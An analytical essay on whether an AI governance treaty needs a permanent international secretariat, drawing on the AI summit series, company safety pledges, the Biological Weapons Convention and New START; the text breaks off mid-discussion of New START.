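# An international secretariat for an AI governance treaty: continuity, independence, funding and inspection

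## What a treaty secretariat is and why states create one

A treaty secretariat is the permanent, salaried staff of an international agreement. A director-general (the title varies) leads the staff, who answer to the agreement's member states. Under most agreements, governments meet for a week or two a year, and the secretariat keeps working between meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has such a staff for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has one for the ban on chemical weapons.

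No treaty with inspectors yet covers frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, in President Trump's words, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Governments have discussed the risks at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. By endorsing the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders have asked UN members to explore founding an international institution. Whether an agreement on frontier models would need a permanent staff, and what money, independence and inspection powers that staff would need, depends on what such staffs do elsewhere and why states pay for them.

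### Treaties and summit declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It may be called a convention, a protocol or a charter, and it may consist of several documents. A state consents to a treaty's obligations through a formal act, most often ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. From then on, the other parties can hold the state to the text, even after the government that negotiated it has lost office. A treaty can also set up an organisation, oblige members to pay for it and require them to admit its inspectors.

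A summit declaration lacks that act of consent. Leaders agree on a text and publish it, and a government that later ignores it risks little beyond its reputation. The text that the French president's office announced on 9 November 2026 is a typical example. According to Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), AI developers pledged to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models, but the announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They could do so because the text was political; companies cannot become parties to a treaty between states. The September call is not binding either, and it establishes no agency, according to Hindustan Times in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

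Some commitments have no written text. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. In remarks carried by The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the rule once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering a "major military operation". Those are different rules, and without a written text neither government can show which one it accepted.

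In arms control, "declaration" also means a state's own report of its facilities, materials or activities, which inspectors then check.

### Who votes and who does the work

Governments vote in a treaty's member-state bodies. Most agreements have a conference of all parties, and many add a smaller board or executive council that meets more often. In the OPCW, every member sits in the Conference of the States Parties and 41 also sit on the Executive Council. These bodies adopt the budget, choose the director-general, and decide how to respond when a member breaks the rules. The secretariat has no vote, but its officials draft the papers delegates vote on, which gives them some influence over how delegates see the choice.

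A secretariat spends much of an ordinary year preparing for the next conference. Months ahead, officials ask members what they want on the agenda, draft the budget and the proposed decisions, and send out translations early enough for ministries to read them. Afterwards they publish the decisions and keep a list of who promised what and by when.

A secretariat receives reports from governments throughout the year. Under the ozone treaty, for example, each party reports how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. The staff compile the figures, compare them with the treaty's limits, and write to any government whose report is late or inconsistent. They can do this check on compliance from their office. Only a few secretariats can also send inspectors to compare a report with what they find on site.

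A secretariat also spends part of the year giving technical advice. In a small country one official may look after several treaties, and the secretariat can give that person a model law, a training course or the name of someone who has solved the same problem. It also organises the expert panels whose findings the conference relies on when it tightens a limit.

A secretariat's work gives an agreement continuity, which means that its records, follow-up, agenda and trained staff carry over from one meeting or government to the next. Members fund this in two ways. An assessed contribution is a mandatory payment for members, with each state's share set by a formula, and any amount unpaid after the due date is called arrears. A voluntary contribution is a payment a donor chooses to make, and the donor earmarks it by deciding what the secretariat may spend it on.

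### Four forms, from weak to strong

Agreements differ in how much their staff can do without asking a member for people, money or permission. The weakest arrangement is a rotating host with no common staff, as in the G7 (the group of large industrial democracies). The chair passes to another member each year, and that government's civil servants prepare the meetings. When the year ends, the files stay in their ministry and the people who know them move to other work.

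A small support unit gives an agreement its first permanent employees, who can keep records and remind members of their commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention has one in Geneva, with a handful of officials who organise meetings and collect members' reports but have no mandate to verify them.

A hosted secretariat does all the yearly work for one agreement from inside another organisation, which employs and houses it. The Ozone Secretariat, for example, is part of the UN Environment Programme in Nairobi. This saves money because the host already has a payroll, a legal office and a building. But the staff must follow the host's rules on hiring and spending, even when the treaty's parties would prefer different ones. Hosted secretariats differ from support units partly in size, since the unit in Geneva is also inside a UN office.

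The strongest form is a separate organisation with its own budget and inspectors, such as the OPCW in The Hague. Its inspectors visit the sites that members have declared. The chemical weapons treaty also allows a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. The IAEA's equivalent system, called safeguards, uses declarations, measurements and inspections to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

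### Why states use formal organisations

States began creating staffed international organisations fairly recently. The political scientists Thompson and Snidal trace the legal equality of European states to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, but find formal intergovernmental organisations in significant numbers only from the nineteenth century. Before that, they argue, states had too little contact with one another to need them. The early organisations handled routine, constant traffic between countries. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, kept a permanent bureau in Berne because letters crossed borders every day and someone had to settle the accounts.

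In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) give the standard explanation of what states gain from creating international organisations. They assume that states set up organisations to serve their own ends, and they identify two properties that make an organisation useful, centralisation and independence.

Centralisation means that a stable structure and an administrative staff handle the members' joint business. Its benefit is mainly efficiency. If fifty states compared reports pair by pair, they would have 1,225 pairs to manage. With a central office, each state sends one report in a common format, and the office's staff can see at once which reports are missing. A shared staff also lets members pool money and expertise that few of them have alone.

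Independence means that the organisation can act with some autonomy within a defined field. This makes its findings more credible. When a government accuses a rival of cheating, third parties will discount the accusation because the government has an obvious motive, but the same finding from neutral staff is harder to dismiss. States may also accept from an organisation what they would refuse from each other. A country that would never admit a rival's officers to a factory may admit international inspectors, even if some of them hold the rival's passport. Abbott and Snidal call this laundering, without implying wrongdoing. They say independence is always partial, since powerful members can ignore an organisation, interfere with its work or dismantle it, but argue that even a partly autonomous body can do things its members cannot do directly.

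Among states that trust each other, centralisation alone could justify a staff. Independence becomes worthwhile when the parties distrust one another, as they would in any agreement on frontier models that included both the United States and China.

Abbott and Snidal also treat organisations as representatives of a community of states, through which members develop shared norms and enforce commitments. This role goes beyond convenience, and its effect is harder to test because an organisation may strengthen a norm or merely express it.

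States may not create a secretariat even when one would be useful. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2014) argue that states choose bodies with neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat when they want more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. In *Low-Cost Institutions*, Abbott and Faude (2020) ask why states founded the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003, a scheme for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, when they could have tried to amend the law of the sea. The Initiative gave them no legal authority to seize such cargoes on the high seas, but it was easy to set up and change.

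In these explanations, states choose an informal body because it suits the job. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, doubts that this is the usual reason. Using a dataset of formal and informal bodies founded since 1950, he argues that officials in powerful states often prefer informal ones because these leave their own agencies free to act abroad as they like, and that politicians use them to bypass opponents at home. If he is right, the absence of a secretariat is weak evidence that an agreement could do without one. Equally, a good record under a secretariat does not prove that the secretariat produced it, because states may give a staff to agreements they already mean to keep.

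### The case for an AI secretariat in four premises

The argument for giving an AI agreement a permanent staff runs as follows.

1. Commitments need upkeep.
2. Upkeep needs permanent staff.
3. The staff are useful only if no single party can direct or starve them.
4. Where compliance is in dispute, the staff must be able to see for themselves.

How strong a body the agreement needs depends on how many of these four points hold. If commitments need upkeep but national officials can supply it, a rotating host is enough. If upkeep takes permanent staff, a support unit or a hosted secretariat may be enough, provided that no single member can control its money or management. A separate organisation with inspectors is justified only if all four points hold.

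States have kept some important agreements for decades without reports, reviews or reminders, which weakens the claim that commitments need upkeep. Diplomatic immunity, for example, has no bureaucracy of its own and no enforcement body. It holds because nearly every government that hosts foreign diplomats has its own posted abroad, and because the victim of a breach knows of it immediately. A secret training run for a frontier model would meet neither condition. A small piece of evidence from AI diplomacy supports the claim. *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (VOA, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was still not operational, and senior officials relied largely on contacting each other directly.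 Two months is a short time, though, and the two governments may have had political reasons to go slowly that follow-up would not have removed.

Whether upkeep needs permanent staff is a separate question. An agreement with no employees of its own that kept its records and pursued its unfinished business through many changes of chair would be evidence against that need. So would a well-staffed agreement that failed to do these things. The Proliferation Security Initiative may be an example of the first kind, since it has run for more than two decades without a secretariat. However, if the same ministry of one large member kept an agreement's records year after year, the agreement did have permanent staff, employed by that member.

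The premise about control concerns a secretariat's actual independence, which is how far it can in practice act against the wishes of a powerful member. Formal independence is the protection from member states that the founding rules give it, such as a fixed term for the director-general or a ban on taking instructions from governments. The premise is too strong for routine work, because an office that translates papers and chases late reports is useful even if a single donor pays for it. It is most plausible where the staff have to announce something that a member would rather keep quiet. A secretariat that depended on one state for its money and still published findings against that state would be good evidence that the premise is wrong. If staff with every formal protection still kept silent, that would suggest that protection in the founding rules is the wrong thing to negotiate for.

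The premise about inspection would be weaker if parties had resolved serious disputes to their own satisfaction without letting inspectors in, using satellite images, national intelligence or data that the accused state volunteered, or if disputes had continued after inspectors gained full access. It applies only to agreements that give the parties something to dispute. VOA reported that Bessent said before the November talks that the two sides would look for ways to share methods of testing advanced AI systems. An agreement confined to that would leave inspectors with almost nothing to do, whereas a limit on training frontier models would give each side a reason to want inspectors inside the other's data centres.

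## What carried over from one AI summit to the next

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023 without a common staff, so the series directly tests the premise that commitments need upkeep. Continuity depends on records, follow-up, a stable agenda and trained staff, and some of these carried over better than others. Hosts passed dates and advice to each other, and two projects staffed by national governments have lasted for years. But the subject of the meetings changed almost every time, and no office was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises.

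| Summit | Host | Official title | What passed to the next host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | The guest list, the format and British co-organisers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | A deadline for companies to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | India's agreement to host |
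| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Joint preparation with Swiss officials, and a host for 2028 |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | Planned cooperation with the United Arab Emirates |

### The agenda followed the host

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how the early meetings worked. It came out a week before the third summit, after a workshop that included organisers of the earlier ones. The British government invited 28 participants to Bletchley Park, counting the European Union as one, and all of them signed a declaration on advanced AI. The next day a smaller group of leaders agreed on a statement about safety testing. Six months later the same 28 met in Seoul in the same format. This handover was easy because Britain helped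 to organise both meetings.

France planned the third summit for more than 90 countries and widened its subject with tracks on topics such as the future of work. According to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, 61 countries signed the final declaration, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain had founded the series 15 months earlier. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned the meeting against regulation that would hold the technology back.

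A permanent staff would probably not have prevented that. The US administration had changed three weeks before the summit, and Vance objected to regulation itself. A staff might still have kept the original subject on the agenda while governments argued about the text. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus largely followed the host's national priorities, as one would expect when the host's ministries write the agenda. In New Delhi, companies made new commitments on usage statistics and on testing models in more languages.

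The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss communications office, BAKOM, describes two priorities in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): prosperity from AI, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The name has changed again. Swiss officials chose "Geneva AI Summit" to express inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

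Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that one of Switzerland's key priorities for the summit is to establish "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance. This suggests that the Swiss see continuity as a problem and don't think such processes exist yet.

Preparations for the summits still depend on the host. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a Swiss ministry leads the work, the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as coordinator. Swiss officials worked closely with India to prepare their offer to host, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). They also expect to work with the United Arab Emirates,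 the host for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Each host therefore passes on some of its experience to the next. But Gianotti answers to the Swiss government, and the summit series has no organization of its own that could keep employing her team after June 2027.

### Company pledges with and without a staff

The best-known output of the series is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Reuters, *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 companies*, CNBC Africa). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each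 company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The pledge had a deadline, which made some follow-up possible, and the British government organised that follow-up. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* announced a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024 at which developers would set out details of their frameworks. Britain was by then a past host with no formal responsibility for the series, and it did the work because it had the officials to do it and cared about the result.

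Many companies published the frontier safety policies they had committed to. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. The count came from outsiders because the commitments included no official verifier. Nobody had the authority to tell the remaining signatories that they were late, or to decide whether a published policy met the terms. Checking whether a company followed its own thresholds would have been harder still, since most of the evidence is inside the company.

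Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process in 2023, and the G7 released a draft code of conduct for developers of advanced AI shortly before the Bletchley summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The code was voluntary, like the commitments made in Seoul. But the G7 later turned to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries that has a large permanent staff. The OECD built a reporting system for the code and opened it in February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers in one place.

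This makes it much easier for anyone to compare companies' answers to the same question and to see which companies have not reported. The Seoul frameworks have no common questionnaire, so a reader has to find each company's document and work out which passages correspond. However, the OECD's staff do not inspect the companies, and an answer may be incomplete or flattering. The two pledges also differ in difficulty, because describing a risk policy takes little effort, while keeping a promise to halt development could mean giving up a product.

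The OECD's involvement is good evidence that an existing staff can administer a voluntary pledge, but weaker evidence that companies behave better as a result. It also shows a limit of relying on another organisation's staff, because China does not belong to the OECD, and Velasco and colleagues warn that a host organisation's membership can reduce trust in a secretariat. China has meanwhile promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

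### The report and the network of institutes

The International AI Safety Report has continued more steadily than anything else the summits produced. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park as a shared summary of the science. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, followed by a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. Outside experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the text, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations comments on it.

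The report also has a secretariat in the UK's AI Security Institute, funded by the British government. Its salaried staff recruit the writers, handle the comments and keep the schedule. The work continued after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, presumably because the refusal didn't affect the staff's jobs or budget.

This supports the claim that upkeep needs permanent staff, although in this case the staff work for one national government. The arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, but that government can end the project by reassigning a few civil servants.

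Governments also formed the network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit, and it first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble*. Its ten members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Government experts from the members test models and compare methods. The meeting overlapped with the British conference on the Seoul commitments, so officials could attend both on one trip.

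The network survived, though with a different purpose. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of the three new names includes the word "safety". The network's new name describes technical work that governments can support even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which may be why the American government stayed.

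So the staff stayed on while their mission changed. If the network had had its own secretariat, that secretariat might have resisted the change, since employees of an international body have more reason to defend its original mandate than officials whose ministers want something else. The network might also have lost its largest member. We can't tell from this case which would have happened, but it does show that keeping trained staff doesn't guarantee keeping the commitment they were hired to serve.

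### Three kinds of secretariat for the summits

In a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues identified the risk of drift, proposed ways to reduce it and compared three arrangements for a secretariat. Thirty people put their names to the memo, including Bengio, the political scientist Duncan Snidal and employees of Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

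Under light coordination, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts in a "troika" like the G20's. Light coordination is cheap and lets the host respond quickly to events. Its drawbacks are that records are patchy, support is uneven, and officials take their knowledge with them when they leave. According to the memo, it also becomes harder to run as membership grows.

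A hybrid secretariat keeps a small core team through several summits and adds people appointed by the current host. The core team provides some institutional memory, while the host keeps its say over the agenda and guests. The team needs regular funding and may react more slowly than a host acting alone. The OECD's support for the G20 is an example of this approach, though it has been controversial.

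A formal secretariat is permanent and independent of the host, with its own staff and funding. It offers the best continuity and can track pledges from one summit to the next. It may also protect the series from powerful participants. But governments have to negotiate its powers and pay for it, and the country or organisation that houses it may gain influence over it.

The authors chose the hybrid, as one of six recommendations:

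1. Hold a summit every year, with smaller technical and ministerial meetings in between to track progress on earlier pledges.
2. Create the hybrid secretariat, and enlarge it only if the work grows.
3. Separate participants into two tracks, one on the governance of advanced AI for the leading AI countries and companies, and a second on public benefits for a wider group.
4. Let countries bid to host, rotate between regions where feasible, and choose the host two years ahead.
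5. Plan the agenda over several years through a committee of the leading countries, while hosts control the second track and their own summit's results.
6. Meet regularly with the United Nations and the network of safety institutes.

Governments have since partly done one of these things by naming the United Arab Emirates in February 2026 as host for 2028, which gave it about two years to prepare. They have not created the core team. That is unsurprising, because the hybrid would require governments to settle who will employ the staff and who will pay them, even for a team of five. They had avoided both questions by improvising.

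The memo notes that governments usually found an organisation by treaty and its staff then organise conferences, as with the climate convention. The AI summits began with the conferences, so a secretariat would have to grow out of meetings that already have customs and absent members. According to the memo, this order keeps early costs low but may make the later negotiation harder. The Paris summit of February 2025 supports this, since a secretariat agreed on afterwards would have needed the consent of governments that could not agree on a declaration.

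### The calls and declarations of autumn 2026

By September 2026 several leaders wanted a more permanent institution. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its 22 signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. They set no deadline for replies and assigned nobody to collect them.

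The first list of names included no leader from Britain, South Korea, France or India, the four countries that had hosted the summits, and none from the United States or China. The governments with the most experience of running the summits were therefore not among those that first asked for an institution, though the list remained open to others.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that France brought about 50 participants to Paris on 9 November. They included the US Treasury Secretary, though the United States did not sign the resulting text. The meeting continued talks that leaders and companies had begun at the G7 summit in Evian in June. France hosted both meetings, so the same government could continue the work.

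In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. They also promised a common evaluation framework and committed to information sharing and early warning systems. This work needs staff to write the format, run the repository, ask for missing results and cover the alert system at night.

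The Declaration provides no office, budget or staff to do this. The closest it comes to naming an operator is the renamed network of institutes, which the signatories say can help make evaluation methods more comparable. They saw value only in "exploring whether" a new cooperation mechanism would help. They also cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork but did not say which companies had kept them. Microsoft and OpenAI signed in both Seoul and Paris. Alphabet and Meta had signed in Seoul but were not on the Dutch government's list for Paris.

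Even that list is uncertain. The Dutch version has nine heads of state and government and nine companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) carried an earlier list from the Canadian prime minister's office, with six leaders, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. Two weeks later President Macron gave the totals as 18 leaders and 11 AI executives, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The declaration was open to new signatories, which explains most of the growth, but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI was on the earlier Canadian list and absent from the later Dutch one.

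A treaty avoids this confusion by appointing a depositary, an official who keeps the authentic text and the list of parties. The work is routine and takes few people. Not having a depositary matters little while everyone remembers the meeting, but it matters much more if a company or government disputes three years later whether it signed.

The United Nations already has permanent staff and has begun to build a separate process. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which issued a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). That month the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The meeting drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as reported in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said 111 of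 the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica.

The panel and the Dialogue have no separate secretariat. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both with existing UN staff and resources, which gives them officials, meeting rooms and a filing system from the first day. The panel has already worked outside its annual cycle, publishing a short study of AI capacity in November. But the officials have other duties, and a UN budget cut could disrupt the work without any government voting to end it. The arrangement is still the closest AI diplomacy has come to permanent international support with nearly universal membership.

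Guterres said in September that there was no time to prepare an AI summit for that month's General Assembly. Ten weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held one in Bridgetown, which suggests that an existing staff can also organise a summit at short notice. The organisers wanted common principles and methods that countries could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

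Guterres went further and asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, in remarks quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The UN's own news service, carried by allAfrica, reported a milder request on the same day, that members begin discussions on a framework, which a government could satisfy with a single meeting. If he did set a deadline, it falls in November 2027, after he leaves office at the end of December 2026. He said he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to the control of AI, Mediafax reported. Unlike the organisers of the Paris Declaration, the UN can count on having staff in place to remind his successor, though they cannot make governments respond.

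### Whether improvisation won the pledges

Defenders of the summits can fairly reply that the series got promises from companies within months, while a formal body might have spent those months debating its rules of procedure. Velasco and colleagues say the flexible format encouraged governments to take part. Hosts could shape a summit to suit their priorities, so their leaders were willing to put their prestige behind it, and their negotiators used that backing to obtain commitments.

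The Carnegie Endowment recounted that, in the days before the Bletchley summit, the White House issued an executive order requiring some developers to report on training runs and tests, and a joint safety body formed by four AI companies named its first director. Six months later, companies from several continents, including at least one from China, signed the Seoul commitments. Treaty talks seldom move that fast, and winning these pledges did not require a permanent staff.

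It is less clear that improvisation produced the earlier success. The format was just as loose in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration, so looseness cannot be the whole explanation. The political moment and the host's determination probably mattered more. Velasco and colleagues note that the strong engagement could also be due to the efforts of the hosts' leaders, and that the first hosts had expertise in AI safety that later ones might lack. The summit series was improvised, but Britain's large permanent civil service prepared the Bletchley summit.

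The companies may also have signed quickly because nobody would check their performance, and the prospect of an official reviewer might have kept some of the sixteen away. This is the best argument against attaching a secretariat to the summits too early, but its strength depends on the purpose of the pledges. Weak follow-up was a reasonable tradeoff if the pledges were meant to get companies to write down a safety policy for the first time. If other governments or rival companies were to rely on them, signatures given because nobody would check were worth much less.

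The hybrid in the Oxford memo would leave a host free to pick its theme, invite whom it likes and press companies for new promises. Its core team would keep the list of signatories and write to those whose reports were late. The objection about speed is therefore a reason not to give a secretariat control of the agenda, but only a weak reason not to pay a few people to keep track of what participants agreed to at the previous summit.

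## Agreements that ran with little or no secretariat

Some important agreements have lasted for years with few or no international staff. They are the strongest evidence against the premise that maintaining an agreement requires permanent staff. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about five people. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals with no international officials. The Financial Action Task Force, which works from an office inside the OECD, has led countries around the world to change their banking laws.

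### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its parties from developing, making, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). A party that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter directly or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the investigation.

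The Biological Weapons Convention's negotiators created no organisation partly because the main powers thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, after advisers concluded that a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for biological ones. Inspection also looked impractical. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, and a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from a vaccine laboratory because both may grow the same microbes in the same equipment. Governments agreed to the ban they could get quickly and left chemical weapons, which armies valued more, for a separate treaty. That treaty was signed only in 1993 and created a full inspectorate, the OPCW.

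The Soviet government broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once, secretly expanding its weapons programme during the 1970s until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States did not believe them, but it had no right under the convention to visit the site, and the dispute lasted until President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

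The analyst Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, still considers it an underlying success. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he writes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and he gives the convention a major part of the credit. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the armies' low opinion of the weapons, because the governments that kept to the ban had little wish to break it. The Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons, broke it.

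### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to add legally binding verification. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories. Staff of a new organisation would visit some of these sites, and a party could request an investigation if it suspected a violation. In July 2001 the US delegation rejected the text, arguing that these measures would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

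The negotiators decided by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that work could have continued under a different rule, as several delegations wanted. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, but it could still have given the other parties an organisation for the United States to join later.

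Many of the parties spent six years trying to create a secretariat. They went without one because a powerful member stopped them, not because they had found it unnecessary. This fits Roger's argument that a missing secretariat may reflect what powerful states want more than what the agreement needs.

### What the support unit can and cannot do

In 2006 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) settled for an Implementation Support Unit. It sits in the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, but the parties pay for it and have renewed its mandate at every review conference since. In 2022 they agreed to raise its staff from three to four. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) records that five officials and an intern served at the December 2025 meeting. This suggests that the unit has found money for at least one more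 post.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the Biological Weapons Convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. That figure is out of date, but the convention's budget is still far smaller than that of the OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) reports that the US delegation put the OPCW's annual costs at about €82 million in December 2024.

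Much of the unit's routine work concerns an annual exchange of information. By 15 April each year, governments should report on their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The unit runs the electronic platform for these reports, which stores every report since 1987. As of September 2025, the most reports received for any one year was 113, so about two-fifths of the parties sent nothing even for that year. Staff can remind those governments and help them fill in the forms, but they cannot check the answers.

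A small dispute in August 2026 showed the value of even this small staff. Review conferences in 2011 and 2016 had asked governments to report "at least biannually" on their scientific cooperation, and delegates in Geneva could not agree whether that meant twice a year or every two years. People who had attended the conferences remembered it as every two years. A support unit document from 2018 recorded the same practice, and the texts in the other official languages confirmed it. Without an archive and people who remembered the conferences, delegates might have spent the day renegotiating a settled point.

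But keeping good records does not help much when the members cannot take decisions. The December 2025 annual meeting was due to last three days but closed on the first, because the 119 delegations could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Guthrie traces similar failures since 2022 to Russian objections over how observers may take part. As a result, members had not properly discussed the convention's budget or the support unit's annual reports since the 2022 review conference. A larger staff could not have solved this, because the staff have no vote.

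### The talks on strengthening the convention

A BWC working group has been negotiating improvements since 2023. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a body to review new science, another to organise technical cooperation, and more tasks for the support unit, including training courses for officials who prepare the annual reports. Some of this work would depend on voluntary contributions, and the unit would have to arrange expert scientific advice within its existing resources.

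By late August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, by the support unit's count. The figure overstates progress, because every party can withdraw its agreement to the parts if the whole fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to legally binding measures and opposed letting a new trust fund take money from donors outside the membership, such as the European Union. The chair had set aside one of the hardest questions, whether the new bodies would also need consensus for their decisions.

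An actual organisation is further from being agreed. In December 2024 the United States proposed one that would cost about half as much as the OPCW and include compulsory "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and the most secure laboratories. Kazakhstan has proposed an International Agency for Biological Security. Russia suggested it could support such an agency if the agency reported to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but other delegations wanted it to answer to the convention's parties.

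The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 will consider its report. CBW Events reported that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that failure could undo several years of work. Success would bring a somewhat larger support unit, the two new bodies and further talks about verification, but no inspectors.

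### How New START worked without international staff

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a stronger argument against an international secretariat, because they worked for long periods. The first, signed in 1972, relied on each side's satellites. The negotiators called these "national technical means" and agreed not to interfere with them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspections.

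New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the numbers at each base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and if one moved to another base, its owner had to notify the other side. The governments sent these messages through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in Washington and Moscow, which were staffed day and night. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

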